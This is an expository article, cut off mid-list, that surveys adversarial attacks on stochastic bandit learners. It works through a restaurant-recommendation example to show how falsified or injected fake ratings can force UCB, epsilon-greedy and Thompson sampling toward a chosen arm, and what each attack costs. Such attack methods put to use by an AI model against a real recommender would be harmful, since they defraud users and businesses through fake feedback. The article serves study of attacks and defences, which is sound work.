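# Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits under Realistic Limits

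## What does a bandit algorithm learn from, and who could falsify it?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. In each round it picks one option, receives a reward from that option, and uses the reward to choose better later. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must also choose which to play next. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) trace the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient. They list ad placement, website design and packet routing among its modern uses.

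Many of those modern uses take their rewards from strangers' clicks and ratings. In an adversarial attack on a bandit, someone falsifies this feedback to try to steer the learner's choices. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) presented what they describe as the first such attack on two of the standard algorithms. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) asked how a learner could tolerate some false rewards.

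### The model and a running example

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an app that recommends restaurants. Each of $K$ restaurants is an *arm*. In round $t$ the app recommends one arm, $a_t$, to one diner, and the diner's rating is the reward $r_t$. Ratings of restaurant $i$ scatter around a fixed mean $\mu_i$, which the app does not know. The bandit is called *stochastic* because each arm's genuine rewards are assumed to be independent draws from that arm's fixed distribution.

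The app gets no feedback on what the diner would have thought of the other restaurants. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the fact that the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes, so collecting information competes with earning reward.

The analysis also needs a limit on the noise, and the usual one is that rewards are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$. This means that large deviations from the mean obey the same probability bounds as those for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(r-\mu_i)} \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. Any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies this with $\sigma = 0.5$ by Hoeffding's lemma, and less noisy rewards satisfy it with a smaller $\sigma$.

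*Regret* measures how well the learner does. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the best arm's mean and arm $i$'s mean, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner has chosen arm $i$ after $T$ rounds. The expected loss from not always choosing the best arm is then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

Strictly, this is the *pseudo-regret*; a stronger version compares the learner with the arm that happened to give the highest total reward. Regret is *sublinear* if the regret per round tends to zero as $T$ grows. A learner with linear regret has in effect failed to learn.

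Several later sections put the same numbers into their formulas. An attacker wants the app to recommend arm $K$, the *target arm*, which diners like less than the other nine arms. All logarithms are natural.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arms | $K$ | 10 |
| Number of rounds (the horizon) | $T$ | 1,000,000, so $\log T \approx 13.8$ |
| Noise parameter | $\sigma$ | 0.1 |
| Permitted failure probability | $\delta$ | 0.05 |
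| Target's mean | $\mu_K$ | 0.3 |
| Mean of each rival | $\mu_i$ | 0.5 |
| Target's gap to the best arm | $\Delta_K$ | 0.2 |
| Each rival's gap to the target, $\mu_i - \mu_K$ | $D_i$ | 0.2 |
| Lowest and highest valid reward | $r_{\min}, r_{\max}$ | 0 and 1 |
| Target height, $\mu_K - r_{\min}$ | $h$ | 0.3 |

The noise level suits graded ratings on which diners mostly agree, but a click model needs a much larger $\sigma$, because a yes-or-no reward with mean 0.3 has a standard deviation of about 0.46.

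### How the learner chooses

According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), always recommending the restaurant with the best average so far fails because the best arm can draw one poor reward on its first try, fall behind, and never be tried again. Its average then stays wrong, since an arm's average changes only when the learner chooses it. Every serious algorithm therefore has some way of trying arms that look bad, and the three that recur in the attack literature do so differently.

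**ε-greedy** tries each arm once. After that, it explores with probability $\epsilon_t$ by picking an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. A common schedule is $\epsilon_t = \min\{1, cK/t\}$ for some constant $c$. With $c = 1$, the running example has about 125 exploratory choices in a million rounds (twelve or thirteen per restaurant), counting the first pass through the arms. Exploration ignores the data, so a restaurant with terrible ratings is as likely to get a random visit as a close contender. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out this inefficiency when comparing the rule with the other two.

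**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, involves no coin. It follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty: compute for each arm the highest mean that the data still make plausible, and choose the arm where that figure is largest. The version that most of the attack papers use, after one initial try of each arm, picks the arm with the largest index

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

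where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward on record for arm $i$ and $N_i$ the number of rewards behind it. The second term is the *exploration bonus*. It shrinks as the arm collects rewards and creeps upward while the arm sits idle. (The 3 is a matter of convention. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's general rule has a free parameter $\alpha$, their guarantee requires $\alpha > 2$, and Jun and colleagues set it to 4.5, which turns the bonus into $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$.)

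Suppose that in round 1,000 of the running example each rival has 110 ratings averaging 0.5 and the target has 9 ratings averaging 0.3. Since $\log 1000 \approx 6.91$, the indices are

- rival: $0.5 + 0.3\sqrt{6.91/110} \approx 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.575$
- target: $0.3 + 0.3\sqrt{6.91/9} \approx 0.3 + 0.263 = 0.563$

and UCB recommends a rival. With only 8 ratings the target's index would have been 0.579, and UCB would have recommended the target in spite of its poor average.

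Without an attack, UCB rarely recommends the target. For this index, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem bounds the regret from each inferior arm by $(36\sigma^2/\Delta_i)\log T + 1.8$. In the running example, only the target is inferior, and the bound is about 27, which corresponds to at most about 133 recommendations of the target in a million rounds. An attacker has to make UCB recommend the target in nearly all of those rounds.

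**Thompson sampling** explores by drawing at random from its beliefs about the arms. It treats the arms' means as draws from a prior distribution and keeps an updated distribution for each. In the simple form that the attack papers study, the algorithm draws a number for every arm in each round from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and variance $1/N_i$, then chooses the arm with the largest draw. With the counts above, the target's draws have a standard deviation of 0.33 and a rival's 0.095, so the target still has the largest draw in roughly one round in six. More ratings of the target would narrow its distribution and make this rarer.

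All three rules use only each arm's average reward from past rounds and, for UCB and Thompson sampling, the number of times the arm was pulled. None of them checks where a reward came from.

### How far an honest average can stray

The attacker usually does not know the true means any more than the learner does, and has to estimate them from the same noisy rewards. Attackers and defenders therefore both need a bound on how wrong an average can be. The one that Jun and colleagues introduced into this literature, and that later attack papers copy, is the *confidence radius*

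$$\beta(N) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log\left(\pi^2 K N^2/(3\delta)\right)}{N}}.$$

The bound guarantees that, with probability above $1-\delta$, the average of every arm's genuine rewards lies within $\beta(N_i)$ of that arm's true mean, for all arms and all rounds simultaneously. This simultaneous guarantee is useful because an attack has to work over the entire run.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed arm and a fixed count $N$, the average misses the mean by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Setting this bound equal to $6\delta/(\pi^2 K N^2)$, the failure probability allowed for each pair of arm and count, and solving for $\eta$ gives $\beta(N)$. The allowed probabilities add up to exactly $\delta$ over all arms and all counts because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$.

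In the running example, $\beta(1) \approx 0.36$, $\beta(100) \approx 0.056$ and $\beta(10{,}000) \approx 0.007$. One rating is almost no help in telling whether a restaurant's true average is 0.3 or 0.5, but a hundred are enough. Unlike the UCB bonus, $\beta$ does not grow while an arm goes unpulled. Its guarantee covers only genuine rewards, so it stops applying to the average the learner sees once false rewards enter it. An attacker who records the genuine rewards separately can still rely on the guarantee.

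### Where false feedback can enter

In large deployments, separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner, so the reward has to travel between them. Jun and colleagues point out that it is exposed when the system joins it to the choice that produced it, and again when the system sends the pair to the module that updates the learner. An attacker at either point can replace the diner's rating with another number. This is the classic attack model, and it requires a great deal of access.

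An outsider cannot overwrite real diners' ratings in the stored records but can register accounts and post invented ones. Zeng, He and colleagues model these as *fake records*, each an arm paired with a valid reward, which the learner processes as if they were real. A fake record can concern any restaurant, including one that the app has not recommended lately. It changes the restaurant's rating count and average, and advances the round counter by one. Any single record has a small effect. For example, one zero-star rating for a rival with 110 genuine ones lowers its average from 0.5 to about 0.495.

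*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who falsifies the arm signal by changing which arm is pulled, without altering the rewards. For example, when an app recommends restaurant A, the attacker sends the diner to restaurant B, and the app records the diner's honest rating of B as a rating of A. The attacker can choose which distribution the reward comes from but not its value.

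Companies often initialise a learner with a log of historical data before launch, a practice called *warm start*. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds fake records to that log and then has no further access. Every reward after launch is genuine, so each one dilutes the effect of the fake records.

Lykouris and colleagues cite click fraud as a real example. A bot runs searches that trigger a competitor's ad but never clicks on it, which makes the ad look unappealing.

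### What the attacker sees, and when

Two attackers with the same access can differ greatly in power depending on when they act within a round. A *strong attacker* sees the arm the learner chose and the reward the environment produced before deciding what the learner will observe.

A *weak attacker* must choose the false rewards before the learner draws an arm. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first sets a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The attacker sees those rewards, the probabilities and the whole history, then sets a possibly false reward for every arm. The learner then draws its arm. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) also lets the false rewards depend on past choices but not on the current one.

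The difference between a weak and a strong attacker matters only if the learner randomises. UCB's choice follows from its data, so a weak attacker can compute it in advance and is then about as well informed as a strong one. If the learner randomises, the weak attacker must falsify an arm's reward without knowing whether the learner will pull that arm.

Terminology varies between papers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call the two adversaries "strong" and "medium", and use "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour altogether. Many papers use "attack" for the strong attacker and "corruption" for the weak one.

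### Success and its price

An attack is *successful* if the learner chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds, written $T - o(T)$, while the total amount of tampering is also a vanishing share of $T$. The limit on tampering matters because an attacker who could falsify every round would succeed trivially. For fake records, Zeng, He and colleagues count only genuine choices of the target, since an attacker could otherwise pad the total with invented ones. Because the definition concerns growth as $T$ increases, it doesn't determine whether 10,000 fake reviews in a million rounds, or 1%, would be cheap in practice.

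Papers count the cost in two main ways. The older one adds up the changes to rewards, and this total is the *budget* $C$. For a strong attacker each round contributes the absolute change to the one reward that the learner sees. For a weak attacker each round contributes the largest change over all arms, so lowering all nine rivals by 0.2 in one round costs 0.2, whichever arm the learner then draws. The newer way is to count fake records, the *injection count*, on the grounds that an invented review takes the same effort whatever it says. (Liu and Lai, whose attacker changes no rewards, similarly count the rounds in which it interferes.)

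The two measures can rank the same attacks differently, so a bound on one is not directly comparable with a bound on the other. Lowering a rival's reward by 0.2 in each of 100 rounds uses a budget of 20, and so does a single change of 20. The single change is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two attacks are equal under a budget without a limit on individual rewards. A hundred fake zero ratings for a rival with a true mean of 0.5 have an injection count of 100 but a total deviation from that mean of only 50.

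### Forcing a target and causing regret

According to Jun and colleagues, an attacker might want to make the learner choose a particular arm, make it avoid one, raise its regret, or mislead it about which arm is best. Most attack papers study the first goal, while most defence papers give guarantees about regret.

Forcing the learner to choose an inferior target arm always causes high regret. In the running example, diners lose 0.2 in nearly every round of a successful attack, close to 200,000 in total. A defence that keeps expected regret below $R$ therefore also keeps the expected number of target choices below $R/\Delta_K$, which is $5R$ in the example. High regret does not always mean that the learner was forced to the target, because an attacker who only wants regret can let it settle on any bad arm. The running example cannot show this difference, as the target is its only bad arm.

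That protection weakens as $\Delta_K$ shrinks, and it vanishes for an arm that ties with the best. If an attacker diverted all the traffic from one of the nine equally good rivals to another, the first restaurant would lose its customers, but regret would be zero because the diners would eat just as well.

Papers also differ on which rewards they use to compute regret. Wang and colleagues use the rewards before tampering, whereas Lykouris and colleagues count the falsified rewards as the ones the learner receives. With a weak attacker of budget $C$, the two versions of regret differ by at most $2C$, because tampering can change the learner's total reward and any single arm's total reward by at most $C$ each.

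## How does an attacker who can rewrite every reward take control?

Jun and colleagues study an attacker who can replace any genuine reward $r_t^0$ with $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ can be any size and the attack cost is $|\alpha_t|$. The attacker knows $\sigma$ and the learner's algorithm but not the arms' means.

### If the attacker knew the means

Suppose first that the attacker knows the means. In Jun and colleagues' *oracle attack*, the attacker subtracts $D_i + \xi$, for some $\xi > 0$, from the reward whenever the learner pulls rival $i$, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Rival $i$'s rewards then have mean $\mu_K - \xi$ and the same noise as before. A rival whose mean is already at least $\xi$ below the target's needs no subtraction.

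These are the rewards of another ordinary bandit problem, in which the target is the best arm. A sublinear regret guarantee covers every set of means, so a learner that has one also does well on this problem and settles on the target. Each pull of a rival adds at least $\xi$ to the learner's regret in the altered problem. If that regret is $R_T$, the learner pulls rivals at most $R_T/\xi$ times in expectation, and the attacker changes rewards only in those rounds. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, the expected total change to the rewards is of order $\sum_i (D_i + \xi)\log T$.

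In the running example with $\xi = 0.2$, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from every rival's rating, so each rival looks like a restaurant with mean 0.1. Each rival is now 0.2 below the target, which has become the best arm. The target was the same distance below the best arm before the attack, so the same bound applies, and UCB pulls each rival at most about 133 times in expectation. The nine rivals together get at most 1,200 of the million rounds, and the attacker subtracts at most about 480 in total.

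An attacker who doesn't know the means could try subtracting the same constant $A$ from every rival's reward. Jun and colleagues show that this *constant attack* succeeds only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap to the target. With a smaller $A$, some rival still looks better than the target, so the learner spends most of its rounds on rivals and the attacker has to keep lowering their rewards. For example, $A = 0.15$ leaves the nine rival restaurants at 0.35, above the target's 0.3, and the attack fails even though the attacker subtracts nearly 150,000 in total. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) points out that an exact tie also fails, because the learner then has no reason to prefer the target. The attacker could choose a huge $A$ to be safe, but would then subtract it every time the learner pulls a rival, even one that needed hardly any lowering.

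### Subtracting just enough

The main contribution of Jun and colleagues is an attack that works out the right amount as it goes. Against UCB, the attacker leaves the first pull of each arm alone. After that, whenever the learner pulls rival $i$, the attacker makes the smallest subtraction that brings the rival's average on record down to

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \Delta_0 .$$

Here $\Delta_0 > 0$ is a safety margin of the attacker's choosing. (Despite the symbol, it is not a gap between arms.) Write $G_i$ for the sum of the rival's genuine rewards, including the current one, and $P_i$ for everything the attacker has subtracted from them so far. The rival's record must then sum to at most $N_i$ times the right-hand side, which gives

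$$\alpha_t = \max\left\{0,\; G_i - P_i - N_i\left(\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \Delta_0\right)\right\}.$$

The $2\beta$ term allows for changes in the target's average. The attacker never falsifies the target's rewards, so the confidence radius applies to their average. That average can be up to $\beta(N_K)$ above its true mean at the time of the attack and later fall to as much as $\beta(N_K)$ below it, a drop of at most $2\beta(N_K)$. The rival's average doesn't change until the learner next pulls that arm. So, with probability above $1-\delta$ over the whole run, it remains at least $\Delta_0$ below the target's until then.

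UCB returns to the rival only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference, which requires $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i} \ge \Delta_0$. Rearranging gives a limit on $N_i$, and with the first pulls included the theorem reads

$$N_i(T) \le n := 2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T, \qquad \text{cost} \le \sum_{i \ne K} n\left(D_i + \Delta_0 + 4\beta(n)\right),$$

where $D_i$ counts as zero for any rival worse than the target. With a margin of 0.06, the running example has $n \approx 347$. The target therefore gets at least 996,800 of the million recommendations, and the attacker pays at most about 1,220.

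The individual subtractions can be large, however. Suppose that every genuine rating happens to equal its restaurant's mean. After the first pass each restaurant has one rating, and in round 11 UCB pulls a rival for the second time. The target has a single pull, so $\beta(N_K) = \beta(1) \approx 0.3603$, and the rival's average has to come down to

$$0.3 - 0.7205 - 0.06 = -0.4805.$$

Two ratings with that average sum to $-0.961$. The first was 0.5, so the second must be $-1.461$, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. To produce it, the attacker has to subtract 1.961 from the diner's rating of 0.5.

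UCB tries the other eight rivals in rounds 12 to 19, and the attacker alters each rating in the same way, which brings the total change to the ratings to 17.6. UCB then recommends only the target until about round 790,000, when the slowly growing bonus outweighs the rivals' very low averages. The next few genuine ratings pull each rival's average back up, and UCB recommends that rival about 300 more times before abandoning it again. The attacker subtracts about 0.26 from most of those ratings, which brings the total change to roughly 730. If the ratings were noisy, the round in which UCB returns to the rivals would vary enormously, because it depends on the single rating that the target had in rounds 11 to 19.

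A larger margin increases each subtraction but greatly reduces the number of rival pulls. With $\Delta_0 = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T} \approx 1.1$, the theorem allows only three pulls per rival, and the bound on the total subtracted falls from 1,220 to about 60. Jun and colleagues found that a margin of this order minimises the total, which is then of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ up to smaller factors, but the attacker must know $T$ in advance. With a fixed margin of about $\sigma$, the total is of order $\left(\sum_i D_i + K\sigma\right)\log T$. They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know $T$ could do better.

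### The attack on ε-greedy, and the simulations

Against ε-greedy, which has no exploration bonus, the attacker only has to keep every rival's average $2\beta(N_K)$ below the target's, with no extra margin. The learner then picks the target whenever it isn't exploring.

The attacker can't prevent the random exploration. Under the usual schedule it brings about $c\log T$ pulls of each rival, and the attacker has to keep the rival's average down each time. The cost is of order

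$$\Big(\sum_i D_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T},$$

leaving out $\log\log T$ factors. In the running example with $c = 1$, where each rival gets twelve or thirteen pulls, the bound comes to about 40.

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards. In one ε-greedy experiment, with a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the learner pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without it. Over ten million rounds, UCB pulled the target in all but 2 rounds under attack and in 156 without it. The total amount by which the attacker changed UCB's rewards built up mostly near the beginning and then grew slowly, for the same reason as in the worked example. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy problems. Normal distributions also have no lowest value, so the simulations could not test what happens if a system rejects impossible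 rewards.

### Why lower the rivals instead of raising the target?

Lowering the rivals' ratings takes less total change than raising the target's. A successful attacker makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, and if each of those pulls needs an increase of a little over 0.2, the increases total more than 200,000 in the running example. An attacker who lowers the rivals' ratings has to change a rating only when the learner pulls a rival, which happens less often the better the attack works.

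The attacker can't avoid this with one enormous false reward early on, because every later pull of the target adds a genuine rating of about 0.3 to its average and dilutes the false one. To hold the average 0.2 too high after $N$ pulls, the attacker must have added $0.2N$ in total, regardless of when. A rival's lowered average isn't diluted while the learner doesn't pull it. Jun and colleagues ran both versions of the constant attack and found that the total change to the rewards grew linearly in $T$ when raising the target and logarithmically when lowering the rival.

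### Attacking a learner whose algorithm is unknown

The UCB attack relies on the formula for UCB's bonus. Liu and Shroff, who also treat the poisoning of stored batches of data, wanted an online attack that works without knowing what the learner runs. Theirs imitates the oracle attack, with a cautious estimate in place of each unknown gap. When the learner pulls rival $i$, the attacker subtracts

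$$\left[\hat\mu_i^0 - \hat\mu_K^0 + \beta(N_i) + \beta(N_K)\right]_+ ,$$

where $\hat\mu^0$ is the average of an arm's genuine rewards, which the attacker records separately, and $[x]_+$ means $\max\{x, 0\}$. With high probability this is more than $D_i$ in every round, so the subtraction always takes the rival's mean below the target's.

In the running example, the attacker would subtract about 0.92 from a rival's first rating if the target had one rating too. After 100 pulls of the rival and many more of the target, the figure is down to about 0.26. Liu and Shroff bound the total cost against any learner with logarithmic regret by order

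$$\sum_{i \ne K} \left([D_i]_+ + 4\beta(1)\right)\log T .$$

They call this the first negative result showing that no good stochastic bandit algorithm can survive an online attack of this kind.

The proof looks weaker than that claim. The gap between the target and each arm whose rewards are lowered narrows as the $\beta$ terms shrink, but the proof applies the learner's logarithmic guarantee as though the gap were fixed. A logarithmic regret bound allows more and more pulls of an arm as its gap narrows. Subtracting an extra fixed margin, as in the oracle attack, would fix this. The size of the subtraction would still drift over time, though, while a stochastic learner's guarantee assumes that each arm's rewards come from one fixed distribution.

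In Liu and Shroff's simulations, with two arms and 100,000 rounds, the attack worked on UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. It changed the rewards by slightly more in total than the tailored attack of Jun and colleagues did against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

Learners with guarantees for rewards that follow no fixed distribution are no safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any no-regret algorithm of this type choose the target arm in $T - o(T)$ rounds while changing the rewards by a total of $o(T)$.

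### How cheap can the attack get?

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) answered the question Jun and colleagues had left open. It showed that an attacker who doesn't know $T$ can also take control of UCB by changing the rewards by a total of order $\sqrt{\log T}$.

An early version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), explains the intuition. To keep UCB away from a rival with $N$ pulls, the attacker must hold its average about $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N}$ below the target's. Multiplying the required reduction by the $N$ rewards in the average gives a cost of about

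$$N D_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{N\log T},$$

which grows with $N$. The attacker should therefore hit each rival so hard at the start that the learner hardly ever comes back. If $T$ is known, one blow of about $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ plus an allowance for noise is enough.

For an unknown $T$, Zuo makes the margin grow exponentially with the number of times the learner has pulled the rival:

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - 3\sigma e^{N_i}.$$

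After $N$ pulls of a rival, UCB can pull it again only once its exploration bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$, reaches $3\sigma e^{N}$, which requires $\log t \ge e^{2N}$. This limits each rival to $\tfrac12\log\log T$ pulls, rounded up, which is two for a million rounds and three for $10^{100}$. The attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_i [D_i]_+$, up to $\log\log T$ factors. In the running example, if UCB tries the target first and ratings equal their means, the attacker subtracts about 1.74 from each rival's first rating, 15.6 in all, and UCB does not try a rival again within the million rounds.

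A similar attack works on Thompson sampling. In Zuo's experiments, with two arms and a million rounds, the learner pulled the rival arm at most twice under the new attacks. The total attack costs in four of the nine settings were as follows.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Rival's gap to target | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
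| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The older attack's total changes to the rewards are close to what a margin of $\sigma$ would produce. With that margin, the attacker would change about 124 rival pulls by the gap plus $\sigma$ each, for a total of 25 in the first row. So much of the improvement probably comes from the larger margin, and Jun and colleagues already knew that a large margin reduces the total change needed when the attacker knows the horizon. Noise matters less for Thompson sampling because the simple form of the algorithm draws with variance $1/N_i$ regardless of $\sigma$.

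Zuo also proved that the total change these attacks make to the rewards is close to the smallest that can work. In one case, there are two arms with normal rewards, and the better arm's mean is $D$ above the target's. If the attacker changes the rewards by less than $D + 0.22\sigma\sqrt{\log T} - 1$ in total against UCB and $T$ is large enough, then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/26$ times, which is too often for the attack to count as a success.

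The reason lies in the last round in which UCB pulls the target. If the attack has worked, that round comes late, when the target's bonus is almost zero. The rival's average must then be far enough below the target's to cancel the rival's own bonus. By the sum above, this requires total reward changes of at least order $D + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, even if the rival has been pulled only once. With the numbers of the running example, the threshold is negative, so the theorem is informative only about growth in $T$.

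Thompson sampling has a lower bound of the same order. For ε-greedy the lower bound is $cD\log T/6$, so the original attack on that learner was already essentially optimal. The bounds differ because the learners explore differently. An attacker who makes an arm look bad early can rely on UCB and Thompson sampling to avoid it, but must alter the reward each time ε-greedy picks it at random. Attacking ε-greedy, with its wasteful exploration, therefore requires a larger total change to the rewards in the long run, although the totals are still similar at a million rounds with $c = 1$.

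### Low regret makes a learner cheap to attack

The reasoning behind the oracle attack leads to a general limit, which Zuo takes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022). If a learner has regret $R_T$ without an attack, some strong attacker with a budget of order $R_T$ can make the learner's regret linear in $T$.

A short version of the argument compares two worlds. In the first, the target really is the best arm, every rival is $\xi$ worse, and nobody interferes. The learner has regret of at most $R_T$ there, so it pulls rivals at most $R_T/\xi$ times in expectation. In the second world the rivals are better than the target by up to $D$, but an attacker lowers their rewards to match the first world exactly. The learner sees the same distribution of rewards in both worlds and must behave in the same way. The attacker's expected cost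 is then at most

$$(D + \xi)\frac{R_T}{\xi} = \left(1 + \frac{D}{\xi}\right)R_T ,$$

while the learner loses $\Delta_K$ in all but about $R_T/\xi$ of the $T$ rounds. With $\xi = D$ the cost is at most $2R_T$. (If the budget is a hard limit, the attacker can set it at twice the expected cost. By Markov's inequality, the money then lasts the whole run with probability at least one half.)

A designer therefore can't prevent the attack by choosing an algorithm with lower regret. Lower regret without an attacker means fewer visits to arms that look bad, so the attacker has fewer rewards to alter. Against a learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, this particular attacker needs to change the rewards by a total of up to order $\sqrt{T}$, but against one with logarithmic regret, only up to order $\log T$. UCB requires even less change, as the $\sqrt{\log T}$ attack shows, so a total change of $R_T$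 is always enough but may not be the minimum. Because of this limit, Zuo judges defences by the share of the best possible reward that they preserve instead of by regret.

The argument depends on the attacker seeing which arm the learner chose before changing the rewards. To create the same illusion for a randomising learner, a weak attacker would have to lower the rivals' rewards in every round, including the great majority in which the learner pulls the target, and the total corruption would be of order $T$.

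## What changes when false rewards must be valid or the attacker cannot watch?

Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB needs ratings that a real app would reject. In the worked example, the attacker had to give each rival a rating of −1.461 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system accepts only rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, a rival's average cannot fall below $r_{\min}$, the *reward floor*, however many of its ratings the attacker falsifies.

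### How the reward floor limits the attack

The attacker keeps UCB away from a rival by holding the rival's average at or below $\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \Delta_0$, which Zeng and colleagues call *suppression*. Valid ratings can do this only if the threshold lies above the floor. In the running example the floor is 0 and the margin $\Delta_0$ was 0.06. If the target's average is 0.3, the attacker needs

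$$0.3 - 2\beta(N_K) - 0.06 > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta(N_K) < 0.12 .$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence radius is

$$\beta(N) = 0.1\sqrt{\frac{2\log(658\,N^2)}{N}},$$

which gives 0.1226 for $N = 16$ and 0.1196 for $N = 17$. The target therefore needs 17 pulls before the attacker can suppress a rival with valid ratings. Zeng and colleagues, whose fake records must also be valid, start from a much stricter assumption: the floor must lie at least $3\beta(1)$ plus the margin below the target's mean. Here that would put it at −0.84 or lower. They then point out that the threshold only has to clear the floor at the moment the attacker acts, which is the condition that 17 pulls satisfy.

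If every genuine rating equals its restaurant's mean, an attacker who leaves the ratings alone until UCB has recommended the target 17 times must wait about 10,000 rounds. By then each rival has about 1,100 genuine ratings averaging 0.5, and the threshold is only 0.0008, so suppressing one rival would take hundreds of thousands of zeros. The attacker does far better by turning every rival's rating into a zero from the first round. UCB then recommends the target for the 17th time in round 35, when each rival has only two recorded ratings, both zeros.

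### How much contamination is enough, and how much is necessary?

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) analyse this zeroing attack for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner pulls a rival. This requires no estimate of any mean and no knowledge of the algorithm. A later section covers the paper's defence, the verification in its title.

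As in the oracle attack, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, this time by its height $h$ above the floor. A learner with logarithmic regret has regret of order $\log T/h$ from each rival in this problem, and each pull of a rival adds $h$ to it. The expected number of false rewards is therefore of order

$$\frac{(K-1)\log T}{h^2},$$

and the total change to the rewards is no larger, since no single change exceeds 1. Rangi and colleagues conclude that $O(\log T)$ contamination is enough to force linear regret on any learner whose regret is normally $O(\log T)$. They also describe a gentler version that lowers each rival's reward by about twice its estimated gap to the target. In that version the smallest such gap takes the place of $h$ in the formula.

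In the running example, a rival whose ratings are all zero has a UCB index equal to its bonus, $0.3\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$. UCB pulls it again only when this bonus exceeds the target's index of about 0.3, so each rival gets 14 pulls in a million rounds. The attacker falsifies 126 ratings and changes them by a total of 63.

The $\sqrt{\log T}$ attack on UCB depends on changing each rival arm's reward once or twice, with no limit on the size of the change. This is impossible when false rewards must be valid, and Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker then needs a total change of order $\log T$ to force linear regret on UCB.

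The proof starts from a property of UCB called conservativeness. This version of UCB gives an arm with $N$ pulls a bonus of $\sqrt{8\log t/N}$. An arm with fewer than $\log t$ pulls has a bonus above 2.8, which exceeds the average plus bonus of an arm with many pulls, because no average exceeds 1. UCB therefore keeps returning to rarely pulled arms regardless of the rewards it sees. Once $t/(\log t)^2 \ge 36K^2$, it has pulled every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times. If the attacker's total change is much smaller than $\log T$, the attacker can shift an average over that many rewards only by an amount that tends to zero.

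This result describes growth with $T$. If the total change is at most $(\log T)^{1-\varepsilon}$, the theorem bounds UCB's regret by a constant times $T$ raised to an exponent below 1, plus the usual logarithmic terms. For ten arms and a million rounds, the smallest exponent the theorem's conditions allow is about 0.97, so the guarantee is weak. The lower bound is also specific to UCB. It implies that no attack can defeat every learner with logarithmic regret using less total change than the bound, but some of those learners might still take less change to attack than UCB does.

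### An attack that never looks at the learner's choices

An attacker who can't see the learner's choices could copy the zeroing attack only by falsifying the rivals' rewards in every round. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) avoids this by falsifying rewards only at the start, while the learner is still trying every arm. The attack has three phases.

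1. For the first $C_1$ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For the next $C_2$ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's reward to 0.
3. After that, the attacker does nothing.

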